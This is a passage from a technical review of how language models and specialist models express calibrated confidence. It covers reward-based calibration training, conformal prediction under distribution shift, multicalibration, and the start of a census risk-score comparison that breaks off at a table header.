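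Damani's team also describes a consistency check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a user could run it on new questions. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidences in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. A model that sometimes answers "Lyon" with 70% confidence and sometimes "Nice" with 60% must be overconfident in at least one of them. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. They exceeded 100% on other datasets, but by less than the totals of the model trained only for correctness.

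### Transfer with the other two methods

Rewarding Doubt and ConfTuner both had large gains on the training task and smaller ones on other tasks. Rewarding Doubt trained on TriviaQA and tested on CommonsenseQA and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. ConfTuner trained on HotpotQA and tested on GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA (questions with hidden reasoning steps) and TruthfulQA. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence before and after training, averaged over the other tasks.

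| Method | Model | Training task, before | Training task, after | Other tasks, before | Other tasks, after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rewarding Doubt | Llama-3-8B | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.365 | 0.204 |
| ConfTuner | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| ConfTuner | Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |
| ConfTuner | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |

The average for Rewarding Doubt combines two very different results. On MedQA, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, ECE didn't improve (0.282 before and 0.293 after), although AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639. As with RLCR, the improvement in discrimination carried over to another task, but the improvement in calibration did not.

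Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a probe to predict correctness from the model's internal activity. On TriviaQA it was slightly better calibrated than the stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.019, but it transferred worse, with an ECE of 0.210 on MedQA and 0.482 on CommonsenseQA. This agrees with the HotpotQA result, but the probe was tested on a different set of answers. In the TriviaQA test with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, for example, 25% of the probe's test answers were correct, compared with 42% in the Rewarding Doubt test.

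Their comparison on TriviaQA included PPO-M and PPO-C, the two repairs for biased reward models, neither of which uses a proper scoring rule for whether the answer is true. PPO-M had an ECE of 0.326 and PPO-C 0.361, about the same as the untrained model's 0.346. Both are much higher than the 0.023, although developers of a competing method ran the test.

ConfTuner's results depended on the training task. After training on HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.041 on HotpotQA and 0.128 on GSM8K. After training on GSM8K, it had an ECE of 0.231 on HotpotQA and 0.075 on GSM8K. Each version was better calibrated on its own training task, as one would expect if training fits the model's stated confidence to a particular mix of questions.

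### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay's team trained models to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. During training, the model answers every question 32 times. Their method, CALIBER, uses the Brier score to compare the first confidence with the share of those answers that were right, and the second with whether the answer it followed was right.

Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so its best estimate is its success rate on that question. Scoring that estimate against whether a single answer is correct would give the same optimum with more noise. After answering, the model may have evidence that this attempt went wrong, and scoring its later confidence against its success rate on the question would remove nearly all the incentive to use that evidence.

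The team trained Cohere models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table shows the ECE of the confidence the models stated after answering.

| Model | Training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7B | Before reinforcement learning | 0.208 | 0.419 | 0.276 | 0.720 |
| 7B | Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
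| 7B | RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B | CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B | Before reinforcement learning | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| 30B | Correctness only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30B | RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| 30B | CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

The 30-billion-parameter model's ECE on GPQA was 0.025, almost the same as on mathematics, so calibration can carry over to a different task. However, the test has only 198 questions, and they require careful reasoning, like the mathematics problems. The mathematics results are slightly optimistic, because the team used the same questions to choose which version of each model to report. It made no further selection for the other datasets.

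Finlay and colleagues treat SimpleQA separately, as a more extreme shift, because every model was right only about 5% of the time and the metrics therefore rest on few right answers. That is a good reason to distrust small differences in AUROC, but a weaker reason to discount the ECE, since SimpleQA has over 4,000 questions and the gap between confidence and accuracy is large. The smaller CALIBER model's average confidence was about 35%. Its Brier score of 0.163 was the best of any method at that size, but a constant confidence of 5% would have scored 0.048. I would not set this result aside, because people most need a model to give low confidence when it knows almost nothing about a subject.

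CoCA-lite, one of the methods in the comparison, is a real example of a constant model. It states its confidence only before reasoning. At 30 billion parameters, its ECE on mathematics was 0.023, practically as good as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508. Its accuracy and ECE together imply that its average confidence was about 80% on all four datasets. That was nearly right for mathematics, where its accuracy was 83%, but far off for SimpleQA, where its ECE was 0.756.

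The team swapped the targets to test whether the choice matters. On mathematics, the training task, the smaller model was calibrated slightly better with the swapped targets (an ECE of 0.024 compared with 0.028). This is unsurprising, since a model that always states its success rate on a question is calibrated on average, even if it can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. On the other three datasets, the original targets gave a lower ECE at both sizes. On SimpleQA, for example, the smaller model's ECE was 0.296 with the original targets and 0.529 with the swapped ones.

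Why CALIBER transfers better is less clear. Finlay's team suggests that the first confidence may capture clues in the question about its subject and difficulty. The larger model's results don't fit this explanation well. Its average confidence before reasoning was between 88% and 94% on every dataset, and on GPQA it was 89% both for questions the model went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong. Nearly all the useful variation in confidence appeared after the model had answered.

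### What a proper reward supplies

A proper reward gives a language model the same incentive that a specialist model's output head has, applied to the event that the grader accepts the model's answer. For HotpotQA, Damani's team required an exact match with the reference text, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong, and a well-trained model would lower its confidence to allow for that. The method also needs questions with answers that someone can check.

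As with specialist heads, a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee that training reaches the optimum. After ConfTuner training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 28.6% of HotpotQA questions correctly but still had an ECE of 0.421, although always stating 29% confidence would have given an ECE close to zero. Ministral-8B did much better with the same scale of confidence values, so the scale alone can't explain the failure. RLCR also worked less well on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.34 to 0.23.

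Even a model that reached the optimum on HotpotQA would be guaranteed to be calibrated only on questions like those in that dataset. SimpleQA asks obscure trivia questions without supporting paragraphs, so any calibration there comes from how the network generalizes, which can be determined only by testing.

### Whether the signal was already there

Guo and colleagues found a weak internal signal of confidence before training, so a proper reward may only expose information the model already contains. Their reward, which was algebraically the same as RLCR's, lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and reduced the share of wrong answers with a confidence above 70% from 88.6% to 3.9%. The network's pattern of activity stayed similar from layer to layer, and its output probabilities changed mainly where it writes the confidence. This suggests that training left most of the model's processing unchanged,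 but it doesn't prove that this processing already held a good estimate of correctness.

Li's team found more direct evidence by freezing Llama-3.1-8B and training only a linear layer to read a confidence from its last internal state. On HotpotQA, this layer had an AUROC of 0.736 and an ECE of 0.058, compared with 0.738 and 0.041 for ConfTuner, which adjusts the model itself. So almost all the information was available before ConfTuner changed the model. Such information can't always be read out this simply. In the RLCR experiment, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.66 for the full cross-entropy classifier.

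The signal may also have little to do with self-knowledge. When Li's team asked ConfTuner's Llama model for its confidence before it answered, the AUROC on HotpotQA was still 0.726, so most of the information came from the question. On GSM8K, where a mistake can happen at any step, stating the confidence first lowered the AUROC from 0.701 to 0.624. The team also trained the Llama model to judge answers by GPT-4o, a larger model. Over five datasets, its judgements had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, and their AUROC was slightly higher. A useful confidence value therefore doesn't require access to the inner workings of the model that answered, though the smaller model didn't necessarily have better information, since GPT-4o had no such training.

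Training does more than expose an internal signal, because that signal may rank one answer above another without giving either a probability. The model needs marked answers to learn that the first should get 80% and the second 40%. The results under shift fit this distinction. RLCR's AUROC hardly fell outside HotpotQA, and Rewarding Doubt's rose on CommonsenseQA while its ECE stayed the same. The ranking seems to come largely from something general in the model, while the conversion to percentages depends on the questions used for training. A user with a new kind of question may therefore be able to keep the ranking, but needs some marked answers of that kind to find out how often answers with a stated confidence of 80% are correct.

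## Conformal prediction and its guarantees under distribution shift

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, uses a sample of a model's answers that have been marked right or wrong to build sets of possible answers. These sets are proven to contain the correct answer at a given rate. Distribution shift usually breaks the exchangeability that the proof requires. Statisticians have proposed several corrections, and each needs some information about the shift.

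### How split conformal prediction works

The most common version, split conformal prediction, sets aside some cases with known outcomes that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the procedure for a target coverage of $1-\alpha$ and $n$ calibration cases:

1. Train a model $\hat f$ on the other data and choose a score $s(x, y)$ that is large when the outcome $y$ fits the model's prediction for $x$ badly. For numerical predictions, the usual score is the error $|y - \hat f(x)|$.
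2. Compute the score of every calibration case.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up.
4. For a new input, return every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, $k = 0.9 \times 100 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If a temperature model's 90th smallest error is 2.4 °C, its forecast of 18 °C becomes an interval from 15.6 to 20.4 °C. The theorem states that the set $C$ for the new case satisfies

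$$P\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

To prove this, we add the new case's unknown score to the 99 old ones. If the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the truth whenever the new score is among the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100. This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is or how its errors are distributed. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the general proof and also shows that coverage is at most $1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)$ if no two scores are equal, so the sets don't reach their target just by being far too wide.

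Very small calibration sets produce infinite intervals. With eight cases and a target of 90%, $k$ is 8.1 rounded up to 9, but there is no ninth score, so the procedure has to return every possible outcome. A finite interval at a 90% target needs at least nine calibration cases.

Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition. Cards from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable even though each card changes the odds for the next.

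### Average coverage and the width of the sets

The 90% is an average over inputs. Suppose 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard, and a single threshold covers 97.5% of the easy cases but only 60% of the hard ones. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 90%, as the theorem guarantees, but a user with a hard case is much less protected. If the mix changes to 20% easy and 80% hard, overall coverage falls to 67.5%. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives the example of drug candidates, where prediction sets for binding strength can have the right coverage overall and still understate the uncertainty for the most promising compounds, the ones chemists will act on.

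The theorem's guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. A particular set of 99 cases may give a threshold that is a little too low or too high, so coverage varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, this falls to about 1 point.

Prediction sets from a bad model are still valid, but they are wide. Consider a language model that answers questions with four options, always states 100% for its choice and 0% for the others, and is right 60% of the time. If the score is 1 minus the stated probability, the true option has a score of 0 on about 60 of the 99 calibration questions and 1 on the rest. The 90th smallest score is 1, so every set contains all four options and is useless, even though it always includes the true one.

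A better score can make the prediction sets smaller even if the model stays the same. Suppose the model can also rank the options, and its second choice is right on another 35% of questions. If the score is an option's place in that ranking, each set needs only two options. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying conformal prediction.

If conformal prediction uses a specialist model's plain error as the score, every interval has the same width, so the width doesn't show which cases are harder. Dividing the error by a deep ensemble's standard deviation makes the intervals wider where that standard deviation is larger. If the standard deviations are all half as large as they should be, the threshold doubles, which corrects the error. Conformal prediction can therefore give an ensemble the coverage guarantee it lacks, but the intervals will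 be wider for harder cases only if the ensemble's standard deviations are larger for those cases.

### Sets of answers from a language model

On multiple-choice questions, the score can be 1 minus the probability the language model gives an option. The theorem then applies as it does to any classifier. It also applies if the probability comes from stated confidence or repeated sampling, as long as the user computes it the same way for calibration and new questions.

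That last condition is easy to break. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and the trained models fixed and changed only how they ran the models. They used four temperatures and three levels of numerical precision (operators often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory). They tested the 12 combinations with eight small language models on four collections of multiple-choice and classification tasks.

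In one comparison, the models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions, at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5. The target coverage was 90%. Average coverage was 90.2% when the models had answered the calibration questions at the same setting, but only 63.9% when they had answered them at a different one, with a worst case of 50.8%.

For example, suppose two options have scores of 2 and 1 before the softmax. Their probabilities are 62% and 38% at a temperature of 2, and 88% and 12% at a temperature of 0.5. Suppose also that calibration at a temperature of 2 produced a rule that keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%. The rule keeps both options at that temperature but drops the second at 0.5, so the set misses the true answer if it is the second option.

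The comparison on MMLU-Pro is unfavourable because 0.5 was the lowest temperature in the test and nine of the eleven mismatched calibrations used a higher one. Across all models and datasets, the same type of mismatch sometimes caused severe undercoverage, sometimes a small loss of coverage and sometimes coverage above the target, so users can't apply a standard correction. Doula and Mühlhäuser describe how operators who know the possible settings in advance can calibrate separately for each one and always use the largest threshold. This guarantees coverage under all of those settings but produces larger sets.

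### Filtering factual claims

Nobody can list every possible answer to an open question, so a prediction set for one needs a different form. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, observed that a vague statement represents a set of more specific statements. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" covers every more specific statement that implies it, including the one that names the farm where he was born. Making an answer less specific enlarges this set, and the answer is correct exactly when the set contains the truth.

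In practice, their method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence value and removes the least certain ones. Calibration determines how many to remove. For each calibration answer, the user finds the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are true, and stay true at any higher threshold. Suppose an answer contains true claims with confidence values of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50, and a false one with 0.60. The method has to remove everything up to 0.60, so this answer's value is 0.60, and the true claim at 0.50 is lost as well. With 99 such answers and a target of 90%, the final threshold is the 90th smallest value. The theorem then guarantees that, for a new question,

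$$P(\text{every remaining claim is correct}) \ge 0.9.$$

Mohri and Hashimoto applied this to GPT-4 and also used GPT-4 to score the claims. The share of fully correct answers rose from 30% to 80% on short biographies, from 78% to 93% on questions from a search engine, and from 75% to 95% on competition mathematics, and the method kept most of the claims. An answer counts as fully correct if a chosen judge finds all its claims supported by a chosen reference, such as Wikipedia. The theorem holds for any judge but doesn't account for the judge's mistakes.

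When false claims have high confidence, the filter removes many true claims along with them. If 15 of the 99 calibration answers contain a false claim with a confidence of 0.99, the 90th smallest value is at least 0.99, and the filter removes nearly everything. It cannot meet the target otherwise, because the confidence values do not separate those false claims from the true ones.

An answer without any claims counts as correct, which can hide such a failure. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the share of answers that still contain at least one claim, and how many of these are fully true. If 60% of the filtered answers are empty and 75% of the rest are fully true, the official figure is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 90%. In the paper's tests, the models were given a suitable reference text, but at high correctness targets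 the filter kept few of the true claims with any scoring method. Larger language models were not reliably better at scoring claims. Small models trained to judge whether one text supports another did as well or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

Removing claims can also damage an argument, since the fourth step of a proof may be unsupported without the third. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to require that the remaining claims be coherent as well as factual.

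Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumption fails. In one experiment, they filtered answers from the small model Qwen3-4B with a threshold calibrated on claims that GPT-4 wrote. The share of correct answers could fall below the target, especially at high targets and most clearly on mathematics. However, the two calibration sets differed in more than which model wrote the claims, because humans judged the GPT-4 claims and a language model judged the others. Some scoring methods kept the share above the target, but only by removing many more true claims, and they did not work as well with other models.

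In another experiment, the team replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones written to look plausible. The share of correct answers dropped sharply as the replacements increased. The test was harsh because the team kept only false claims that a language model accepted as something it might have written. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers brought the share of correct answers back to the target, but many more answers were left empty. The guarantee still failed when the share of false claims in the test answers was underestimated, and a real user would not know that share.

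### Weighting by a likelihood ratio

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the user can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. Tibshirani and colleagues weight each case by the likelihood ratio $w(x)$, which is the density of input $x$ in the new conditions divided by its density in the calibration data. For a new input $x$, calibration case $i$ gets the mass

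$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)},$$

and the new case gets $w(x)$ divided by the same sum. Because the new case's score is unknown, the method treats it as infinite. The threshold is the smallest value such that the scores at or below it have a total mass of at least $1 - \alpha$. With equal weights and 99 calibration cases, every case has a mass of 0.01, and the threshold is again the 90th smallest score.

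Weighting the calibration cases restores the coverage guarantee under covariate shift, provided that the weights are correct and that every kind of new input could also have occurred among the calibration cases. The guarantee applies to average coverage over the new mix of inputs, and there is still no guarantee for individual inputs.

Suppose the calibration data are 80% easy and 20% hard, and the new mix is the reverse. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for easy cases and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for hard ones. With 100 calibration cases, these weights give the 80 easy cases a total weight of 20 and the 20 hard cases a total weight of 80, which matches the new mix. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, the number of cases from the new mix that would provide about as much evidence. A common rule of thumb estimates it as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their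 squares, which here is 100²/325, or about 31.

With a more extreme weight, the method can't give a finite interval. Suppose 99 calibration cases each have a weight of 1 and the new case has a weight of 25. The new case then has 25/124 ≈ 0.20 of the mass, all of it at infinity. A 90% target allows at most 0.10 there, so the interval is infinite, as it would be for any new case with a weight above 11. This is reasonable, because 99 cases contain little evidence about inputs that are 25 times as common in the new conditions.

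Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear model, calibrated its intervals for 90% coverage, and then resampled the test cases so that some kinds of wing section and sound frequency became more common. Across 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the original test cases but only 82.2% of the resampled ones. Weighting raised coverage of the resampled cases to 90.8%, though coverage varied more between splits because the effective sample was smaller. The researchers knew the true weights because they had created the shift, but users normally have to estimate them.

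One way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs, which doesn't require any new outcomes. If the classifier saw equal numbers of both and gives an input an 80% probability of being new, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The coverage guarantee then depends on how well calibrated the classifier's probabilities are. If the classifier is overconfident and gives 95% instead of 80%, the estimated weight is 19.

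The problem is worse for text because prompts can differ in so many ways. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) convert each prompt into several hundred numbers that represent its meaning, and estimate the weights from those. Even then, a new prompt from an unfamiliar subject can get so much weight that the prediction set contains every possible answer. They therefore replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight among the calibration prompts. In the example with a weight of 25, this would reduce the mass at infinity from 25/124 to 1/100 and make the threshold finite.

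The original proof does not cover these smaller sets, so Lin and colleagues prove a separate bound for them. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, they report more reliable coverage than with ordinary conformal prediction, especially under large shifts. The smaller sets are more useful, but they no longer signal that a prompt is unfamiliar, as an infinite set would have.

Weighting by inputs can't correct for every shift that occurs with language models. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's experiment, the mix of questions was the same before and after the shift, so every weight would be 1 and the threshold would not change.

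### Bounding the loss of coverage

Sometimes a user expects the data to drift but doesn't know how. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limit how much coverage can be lost in that case. Let $Z$ be the whole sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with the new case and case $i$ swapped. If the user chooses a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each case in advance, then

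$$\text{loss of coverage} \le \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

Here $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases does not change the distribution, so every distance is 0 and the full guarantee holds.

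The formula also shows why older data should get less weight. Suppose 50 calibration cases are old, with a distance of 0.4, and 49 are recent, with a distance of 0.02. With equal weights, the loss is at most 20.98/100, or about 21 percentage points, so a 90% target guarantees only 69% coverage. If each old case gets a weight of 0.1 and each recent case keeps a weight of 1, the loss is at most 2.98/55, or about 5 points, and the guarantee rises to about 85%. A common choice is to shrink the weights steadily with age, for example by 1% per time step.

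Barber and colleagues applied their weighted version of conformal prediction to records of electricity use in Australia. Over a long stretch, its coverage stayed close to the 90% target, while that of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below it. They also prove a tighter bound on the loss of coverage that uses the scores instead of the full data. If the drift is in something that doesn't affect the model's errors, the scores hardly change and little coverage is lost.

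This approach tolerates changes in the relation between input and outcome, which likelihood-ratio weighting does not. It also keeps its full guarantee if no shift has happened, whereas likelihood-ratio weights can lose theirs if a user applies them to data that have not shifted. The theorem guarantees a small loss of coverage if the weighted distances are small, but those distances depend on outcomes that the user hasn't seen, so the user can't compute the bound.

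### Coverage for every input, or for chosen groups

The ideal guarantee would be 90% coverage for each individual input, which would hold under any covariate shift. Gibbs and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk (2012) and Barber and colleagues (2020) that, with finite data and no assumptions about the distribution, no method can achieve this exactly without giving useless sets.

This is because a finite sample can't rule out unusual outcomes at one particular input. Suppose a method returns a finite interval at an input $x$ with continuous measurements. Suppose also that there is a second distribution in which outcomes lie far outside that interval, but only for inputs very close to $x$, which make up one case in a million. A calibration set of 1,000 cases would contain none of them 99.9% of the time. The method would then return the same interval under both distributions, and under the second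 it would miss almost every outcome near $x$. To keep its guarantee under every such distribution, it would have to return an infinite interval about 90% of the time.

Coverage within a few large groups is possible. If the only relevant distinction is between easy and hard cases, a user can calibrate on 99 cases of each and get 90% coverage for both. Gibbs and colleagues extend this to overlapping groups and to other shifts that the user specifies in advance. They start from the fact that exact coverage at every input is equivalent to

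$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[f(X)\bigl(\mathbb{1}[Y \in C(X)] - (1-\alpha)\bigr)\Bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } f.$$

Their method requires this only for functions in a chosen class. If the class contains just the constant 1, the result is ordinary average coverage. If the class contains a function that is 1 for patients over 70 and 0 for everyone else, patients over 70 also get 90% coverage. A non-negative function can also describe a covariate shift, with $f(x)$ as the likelihood ratio up to a constant factor. By letting the threshold vary with the input, the method guarantees coverage under all the shifts in the class at once, whereas Tibshirani and colleagues need to know which single shift has occurred.

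More groups require more data. For a list of groups $\mathcal G$, coverage in group $G$ is at least $1-\alpha$ and at most

$$1 - \alpha + \frac{|\mathcal G|}{(n+1)\,P(X \in G)}.$$

With 999 calibration cases and 20 groups that each contain a tenth of the population, the last term is 20/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.2. The upper limit on coverage is then above 100%, so it doesn't rule out prediction sets that contain every possible answer. With 9,999 cases, the term falls to 0.02. A randomized version of the method has exact coverage at any sample size.

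Exact coverage is again impossible for very rich classes, which can approximate any covariate shift. For these classes, Gibbs and colleagues estimate the coverage their method will have under a given shift, and in a simulated example the estimates closely matched the actual coverage. A user would then know, for example, that sets built for 90% coverage have only 84% under that shift. All these results assume that the relation between input and outcome stays the same.

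### Multicalibration

The same idea works for probabilities. A forecast $f$ of whether an event $Y$ will happen is multicalibrated over a class of functions $\mathcal C$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(X)\,(Y - v) \mid f(X) = v\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal C \text{ and every forecast value } v.$$

If the functions in $\mathcal C$ mark groups, the forecast has to be calibrated within each group. If the groups are easy and hard questions, the constant 70% model does not meet this requirement, but the model that assigns 80% to easy questions and 30% to hard ones does.

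Multicalibration protects against covariate shift as long as the likelihood ratio $w$ belongs to the chosen class. The shift weights each case by $w(X)$, so among cases with a forecast of $v$, the average error under the new conditions is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[w(X)(Y - v) \mid f(X) = v]$, which is 0 by the definition of multicalibration. This protection is narrower than that of the ideal predictor under a proper scoring rule, which covers every covariate shift within the range of the training data, but it doesn't require the model to give the true probability for every input.

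A developer can get close to multicalibration by repeatedly relabelling forecasts, as in Błasiok and colleagues' theorem, but within one group at a time. Correcting an average error of $\delta$ in a share $m$ of all cases lowers the expected Brier score by $m\delta^2$. The score can't fall below 0, so if every correction involves at least 1% of cases and an average error of at least 0.1, the process stops within 10,000 steps. Without enough labelled cases in every group and confidence range, the developer will fit noise.

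A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, only requires the average forecast in each group to match how often the event happens in that group. For example, a model might assign 20% confidence to its answers on half of the hard questions and 40% on the other half, and be right 30% of the time on each half. Its average forecast of 30% is then correct for the hard questions, although each individual forecast is off by 10 percentage points. Gibbs and colleagues' coverage condition is a form of multiaccuracy in which the event is that the prediction set contains the true answer and the forecast is always 90%.

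*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its method is designed for a population made up of several domains whose proportions may change in unknown ways, and it adjusts the conformal procedure with a classifier that estimates which domain an input belongs to. The paper proves that one version has the target coverage if the classifier is multicalibrated, and another if it is multiaccurate. In a test on detecting false statements by language models, the share caught was close to the target on average with both the new method and ordinary conformal prediction, but it varied less with the new one. This helps a user who faces one particular mix of domains, although the gain is smaller than the theory might suggest.

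### Correction from feedback

If the true outcomes arrive soon after the predictions, the procedure can correct itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed a method that adjusts the intended miss rate after every case. If $\alpha_t$ is the intended miss rate at step $t$, $\alpha$ the long-run target and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

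With a target of 10% and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, a miss lowers the intended rate by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.1 points, so nine hits cancel out one miss. If the rate falls below 0, the method returns every possible outcome, and if it rises above 1, it returns an empty set.

These rules guarantee the average miss rate without any assumption about the data. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

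$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The intended rate can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, so the right-hand side shrinks as $T$ grows. If the intended rate starts at 10%, the actual miss rate over 10,000 steps is within 0.91 percentage points of the target, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) points out that this guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the stream of cases. After a sudden change, a method that starts at 10% with these settings can miss 12 times in a row before it returns every possible outcome. If short storms interrupt long periods of calm weather, most of the misses may happen during the storms while the long-run miss rate stays at 10%. A procedure that returned every possible outcome nine times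 out of ten and none the tenth time would also meet the target.

Weather forecasters get regular feedback because they can soon compare each forecast with an observation. Such feedback is rarer for language models because users seldom report whether an answer was right, and those who do may not be typical.

### Evidence from unlabelled inputs

New inputs without outcomes still contain some information about the loss of coverage. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use them to bound the average loss over all possible coverage targets. If $F_P$ and $F_Q$ are the cumulative distributions of the scores in the calibration data and in the new conditions, and $p$ is the density of the calibration scores, the average loss is at most

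$$\int p(s)\,\bigl|F_P(s) - F_Q(s)\bigr|\,ds.$$

A looser version replaces the integral with a multiple of the optimal transport distance, the least average movement needed to turn one distribution of scores into the other.

Computing $F_Q$ requires the true labels of the new cases. But a classifier's true label must be one of its options, so the true label's score lies between the lowest and highest scores among them. These two extremes limit $F_Q$ and give a bound that needs no labels. This bound holds even if the relation between input and outcome has changed.

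The bound can be very loose. Suppose the score is 1 minus the label's predicted probability and the classifier is almost certain about every new image. The lowest score for each image is then close to 0 and the highest close to 1, so the bound on the loss is close to 1, which is uninformative. Correia and Louizos also try narrower limits, based on the scores of a random label and of a label drawn from the model's own probabilities. These limits usually enclosed the true distribution in their tests, but they are not guaranteed to, and they are likely to fail when the model is overconfident.

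The team found the bounds more useful as a guide for reweighting the calibration cases. They choose the weights that minimize the bound, and report that this can reduce the loss of coverage on corrupted photographs and wildlife camera images. However, the average loss over all coverage targets can shrink while the loss at the target a user cares about grows. An average loss of 2 percentage points could include a loss of 10 points at the 90% target.

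### Arbitrary and unknown shifts

All these repairs use information beyond the original calibration cases, such as a known likelihood ratio, a list of possible shifts or a stream of new outcomes. Barber and Tibshirani write that none of the extensions that reweight the calibration data is reliable if the shift is unknown and may be large and abrupt. Correia and Louizos also write that coverage can't be guaranteed under an arbitrary new distribution.

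For any procedure that leaves out at least one possible answer each time, there is a distribution under which the correct answer is always among those left out. The calibration cases can't rule out this distribution because they came from a different one, and new inputs without outcomes can't rule it out either. For example, after an election, a prediction set calibrated on last year's answers may contain only last year's office holders, however many new questions the user collects.

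## Specialists and language models tested on the same task

Most published calibration figures for specialist models can't be compared with those for language models, because they come from different kinds of task. A specialist model usually forecasts an outcome that its inputs don't fully determine. For example, two patients with identical records can fare differently, so even an ideal model often has to give a probability such as 30%. Researchers usually test language models on questions with one right answer, which an ideal model would always answer correctly and with 100% confidence. A model that always states near-certainty can therefore look well calibrated on easy questions but be badly calibrated when predicting patient outcomes.

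Many studies also don't measure calibration. *CURA* (2026), which proposes a way of calibrating clinical language models, notes that the vast majority of earlier studies of such models focused on discrimination. A low ECE can mislead if the outcome is rare. If 2% of patients die, a model that predicts a 0% risk for every patient has an ECE of 0.02.

### Risk scores from census data

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) made the first systematic comparison on open outcomes. It took records from a 2018 US Census survey, rewrote each person's answers as short sentences, and gave them to 17 language models with 2 to 141 billion parameters. The main task was to predict from ten characteristics whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Four other tasks covered employment, public health insurance, travel time to work and moving house. The baselines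 were logistic regression and XGBoost, a program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Both were trained on data from 1.5 million people in the same survey, while the language models received no examples.

The team obtained probabilities in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, they compared the token probabilities of the options "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of the options. In the chat version, they asked the model to write the probability as a number. The table shows some results for income. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen high earner received a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner.

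| Model | ECE, multiple choice | Brier, multiple choice | AUROC, multiple choice | ECE, number | Brier, number | AUROC, number |
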